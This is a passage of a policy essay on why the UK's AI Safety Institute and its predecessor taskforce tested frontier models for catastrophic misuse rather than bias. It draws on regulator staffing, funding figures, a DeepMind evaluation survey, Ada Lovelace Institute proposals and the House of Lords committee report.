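The better reason for testing autonomy is that nobody could check the companies' results. The UK government pointed out that the companies' safety research had no common standard of quality, and that outside evaluations would be free of commercial pressure. Witnesses described a similar problem to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee for its report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). OpenAI told the committee that scientific ways of measuring the risks of frontier systems were "still nascent". Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said that experts had well-understood warning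 signs for pandemics but had not agreed on any for an AI catastrophe.

Outsiders couldn't check a developer's claims about catastrophic risks before a model's release. This was a real gap, but it also applied to claims about bias.

### The regulators responsible for bias

In their white paper of March 2023, ministers had left bias to existing regulators instead of creating a new one for AI. They asked these regulators, of which Britain has about 90, to apply five principles in their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness (which included avoiding bias), accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. The principles had no legal force, but equality and data protection law did. A central team of officials would coordinate the regulators and look for gaps.

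The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked ten regulators what staff they had for this work. Five of the replies show how much they differed:

| Regulator | Data scientists | Staff working on AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | None | None |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | 2 | 1.5 |
| Information Commissioner's Office (data protection) | Not given | 9, with many more on related issues |
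| Ofcom (communications) | 60, including machine learning experts | None full-time, but over 20 on related work |
| Financial Conduct Authority | More than 75 | 3 in an AI laboratory, 5 on new technology |

British regulators as a group did not lack technical staff, but the equality commission, which enforces discrimination law, had the worst shortage. It wanted data scientists but had little money to hire them, and the committee found that the commission also lacked the funds to pursue legal remedies. Even the better-staffed regulators may not have been able to test a chatbot, since that is a different job from analysing market data. In their replies, they repeatedly cited a lack of expertise in technical audits.

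Regulators also had trouble reaching the companies that build the models. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives women worse mortgage advice than men. A regulator can investigate the bank, but the bank did not train the model and may not know why it behaves this way. The equality and data protection regulators both believed their powers extended to developers. The committee noted that in practice they might have to request information through the company using the model, and it was unclear how well that would work. The Royal Academy of Engineering told the committee that no regulator was directly responsible for bias in language models.

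In November 2023, eight months after the white paper, regulators still did not know what form the central team would take. The department said the team had 23 staff.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) probably knew more about biased algorithms than any other part of government. Bias had been a core focus since the centre was set up in 2019, according to CDEI's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023), and in 2020 it published a review with recommendations for government, regulators and industry. But it worked mainly through reviews, advice and, later, grants. There is no sign that it tested frontier models itself or that the companies had offered it early access.

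So although laws and regulators covered bias, no public body outside the taskforce appears to have had both the staff and the access to test an unreleased model for it. By the government's reasoning, this was also a gap in capacity.

### What the state spent on bias

The UK government set aside little money for work on bias. In October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, it opened the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which offered up to £400,000 in total and up to £130,000 per project. Peter Kyle later cited the challenge as a reason for leaving bias out of AISI's work. The Open University, one of the winners, reported that 75 teams applied and four received funding. The taskforce's £100 million was more than 200 times the roughly £465,000 that the challenge eventually paid out.

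That ratio exaggerates the difference. The £100 million covered two financial years, and the budget for the first was £35.5 million. Only 13.4% of this, or about £4.8 million, was for day-to-day costs such as salaries. The challenge was worth about a tenth of that £4.8 million. Some of the £54 million that the government announced in June 2023 for research on secure and trustworthy AI may also have gone to work on discrimination.

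The taskforce's budget could pay for tests of the leading companies' models, while the challenge's budget paid for ways to reduce bias in particular systems. The Open University's project, for example, concerned a dashboard that about 2,000 of its staff use for early alerts about students. Such a project may help the people affected more than a benchmark would, but a minister couldn't use it to find out whether the next chatbot will be biased.

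In February 2024 ministers promised another £10 million to train and equip regulators for AI. An equal split among 90 regulators would give each about £110,000 to cover every kind of AI risk. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, acknowledged in the government's reply to the Lords committee that the money would not fix everything.

### How much the academic tests covered

The defence is stronger in its claim that academics had already built tests for bias. The best evidence comes from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a 2023 survey by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind. One of them, William Isaac, also reviewed the government's discussion paper that October. The team collected every safety evaluation it knew of that someone had applied to a generative AI system by 10 October 2023, and sorted the evaluations by type of harm.

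They found 83 evaluations of how models represent different groups, but few for several other harms, including the release of private or hazardous information. A taskforce looking for neglected subjects would therefore have had a reason to test for the release of hazardous information rather than for stereotypes. But evaluations were also scarce for harms to employment and equality, which are central concerns of AI ethics researchers.

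The 83 evaluations were also narrower than their number suggests. Sixty covered only text, and about one in six dealt with links between gender and occupation. Weidinger and colleagues found that these evaluations did not cover bias by disability, age, religion, nationality or social class. AISI's comparison of career advice for richer and poorer teenagers therefore addressed one of the gaps in the academic work.

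The survey also found a second kind of gap. Weidinger and colleagues divided evaluations into three layers, which AISI's career test can illustrate:

- **Capability:** what the model produces, such as the careers it recommends to each teenager.
- **Human interaction:** what happens when people use it, such as whether teenagers follow the advice.
- **Systemic impact:** what happens across society, such as whether fewer poor students apply to become diplomats.

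According to a summary by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, 85.6% of the evaluations in the survey examined only the model's capabilities, 5.3% examined human interaction and 9.1% examined systemic impact. The original paper also describes evaluations of the last two kinds as rare. The percentages are less precise than the decimals suggest, because the survey included only work its contributors knew about.

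This second gap affects both sides of the dispute between safety and ethics researchers, since tests for misuse and tests for bias can both examine only the model's output. CREST, which focuses on security, recommends that testers of misuse also study what attackers prefer, how their groups work and how readily they adopt new technology.

If AISI wanted to work where the fewest people were working, human interaction was the obvious choice. Its human uplift studies and its later research on how chatbots affect their users both belong to that area. This makes its move from bias to psychological effects easier to defend, since fewer people were working in the area it moved into. But it could have studied bias in human interaction too, for example by testing whether teenagers act on unequal advice.

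### Where a small team adds most

In late 2023 Ian Hogarth told the Lords committee that there was "a certain urgency to the national security challenge", and that the government should deal with it before turning to AI's opportunities. That is a sensible order for a team with a few months and a few dozen people. Such a team should work on problems that nobody else can handle now before those that a regulator can handle later.

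The difficulty with this argument is that the taskforce's most unusual assets, its skilled testers and the promise of early access to models, were useful for testing almost any risk. Rerunning the career test would also have taken far less work than an uplift study.

A team of 30 that assigned one person to test for bias would have used about 3% of its staff. The need to focus on neglected dangers justified giving most of the effort to biology, cyber attack and autonomy, but it did not justify leaving out a test that took so few staff and that nobody else in government was likely to run.

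### The proposal to test with sector regulators

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to change how it tested as well as what it tested. Before the summit, the institute's *Mission critical* (2023) had called "AI safety" a contested term with no agreed definition. Half a year later, its *Safety first?* (2024) argued that AISI's approach did not provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe.

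Its fullest evidence is in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), for which researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society. They found that evaluations were useful for exploring what a model can do, but could not establish by themselves that it was safe. A developer may have trained a model on the test questions. Small changes after a test can make a model behave differently or remove its safeguards. The people affected by AI systems seldom help to design the tests. In *Safety first?*, the institute added that current methods were particularly bad at assessing effects on minority communities.

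It proposed that AISI work with sector regulators to test particular products where people use them. One candidate was Red Box, an AI tool the government was piloting. Testers could study whether it worked, what risks it created and how it affected the officials using it. Such a partnership would combine the regulator's knowledge of which failures matter in its sector with AISI's knowledge of how to look for them.

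The institute also wanted laws that would give AISI and regulators access to models and training data, and the power to block unsafe releases. It noted that established safety regulation typically costs more than £100 million a year, while AISI had about £100 million for two years.

These proposals are in some tension with the Ada Lovelace Institute's own research. In July the institute ranked three uses of evaluations by how practical they were at the time. Exploring risks ranked first, followed by investigating a particular company and then deciding whether a model may go on sale. The proposals might therefore have given regulators the power to block a model before they had tests good enough to justify using it. The institute answered that regulators in other industries can demand better tests because they have such powers.

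Testing in context works well for bias, because a biased recruitment tool has an employer, applicants and a regulator. It works less well for misuse, because a hacker does not belong to a regulated sector. The proposal would therefore have complemented AISI's security tests but could not have replaced them. It also depended on regulators having staff to do the testing. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a joint paper from the Tony Blair Institute published in September 2024, found that many regulators still lacked the resources and powers for this work.

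### The case for keeping "AI safety" narrow

Some people thought it would be a mistake to ask one institution to cover all these harms. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), an article for the news site Semafor, reported their concerns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, said that extinction and unfair bank loans were different problems and needed different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, advised people to name the specific danger they meant.

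Albergotti agreed, and compared AI safety with workplace safety. The US agency that protects workers from injury does not also have to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs or cut carbon emissions. No single organisation could do all of that well. Broadening safety to include disputes over the ethnicity of people in generated images was also politically risky, because conservatives might then dismiss all safety work, including work on biological weapons, as "woke AI".

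Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's AI Bill of Rights, disagreed about the history. She told Albergotti that AI safety had always covered a wide range of harms, and that Britain's institute was trying to narrow it.

The fear of politics was reasonable. President Trump later made "ideological bias" a target of federal policy, and in 2025 the British government named bias and freedom of speech together when it excluded them from AISI's work. The American institute, which Albergotti described as covering everything from nuclear weapons to workforce skills, ended up with much less money than the British one, but the change of president may explain that better than the breadth of its task.

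The US workplace safety agency can ignore discrimination because a separate agency handles it. Britain's nearest equivalent to that second agency, the equality commission, had no data scientists. Anyone who uses the comparison with workplace safety to argue that AISI should stay out of bias should also want the government to pay someone else to test for it.

### The Lords committee and the size of the risk

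A gap in testing does not show that the untested risk is large. No government department tests chatbots for bad gardening advice, for example, and few people would call that a failure of state capacity. To justify its priorities, the taskforce also needed some reason to think catastrophic harm was plausible.

In February 2024, after hearing from 41 expert witnesses, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that language models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe within three years, though it could not rule this out. It used the scale in the government's National Risk Register, on which a catastrophe means more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. The committee was almost certain that language models would not threaten humanity's existence within three years, and thought it highly likely that they would not do so within a decade.

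It predicted that the more immediate security risks, such as cyber attacks and disinformation, would have a minor to moderate impact, a range that extends up to 200 deaths. It discussed bias separately, as a social risk, but noted that bias could also cause deaths if AI systems regularly misdiagnosed patients from minority groups.

An unlikely disaster may still be worth testing for. A 1 in 500 chance each year of an event that kills 5,000 people means ten expected deaths a year, the same as a harm that kills ten people every year. Nobody had reliable probabilities for such a calculation, which was a reason to investigate. The committee called the absence of warning signs an "intelligence blind spot" and wanted AISI to publish an assessment of the possible routes to catastrophe as an immediate priority. Later results also support the early work on cyber attacks, since by April 2026 a model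 could complete a simulated attack on a whole company network.

The committee wanted AISI to develop robust ways of finding and reducing social harms without abandoning catastrophic risks, and to appoint ethicists and social scientists among its advisers. More broadly, it judged that the government was "not striking the right balance between innovation and risk". McLean had told the committee that the government's work was still balanced, even if its public statements were not. The committee acknowledged some evidence for this, including the £400,000 fairness challenge, but was not persuaded.

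Donelan (2024) replied for the government in April. She wrote that its register of AI risks covered immediate risks, such as bias, as well as catastrophic ones, and that AISI's first stage of testing would include societal harms alongside misuse and loss of control. AISI was also working with ethicists and social researchers.

However, listing a risk in a register does not mean testing for it. The reply also weakened the government's case for leaving bias to regulators, because Donelan reported early findings that existing laws and powers could make it hard to hold AI developers to account for some of the risks their models create. She promised to look for gaps in what regulators could do.

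In a second letter, on 16 May, Donelan (2024) again described the government's strategy as balanced. Four days later AISI published its first technical results, which contained nothing on societal harms.
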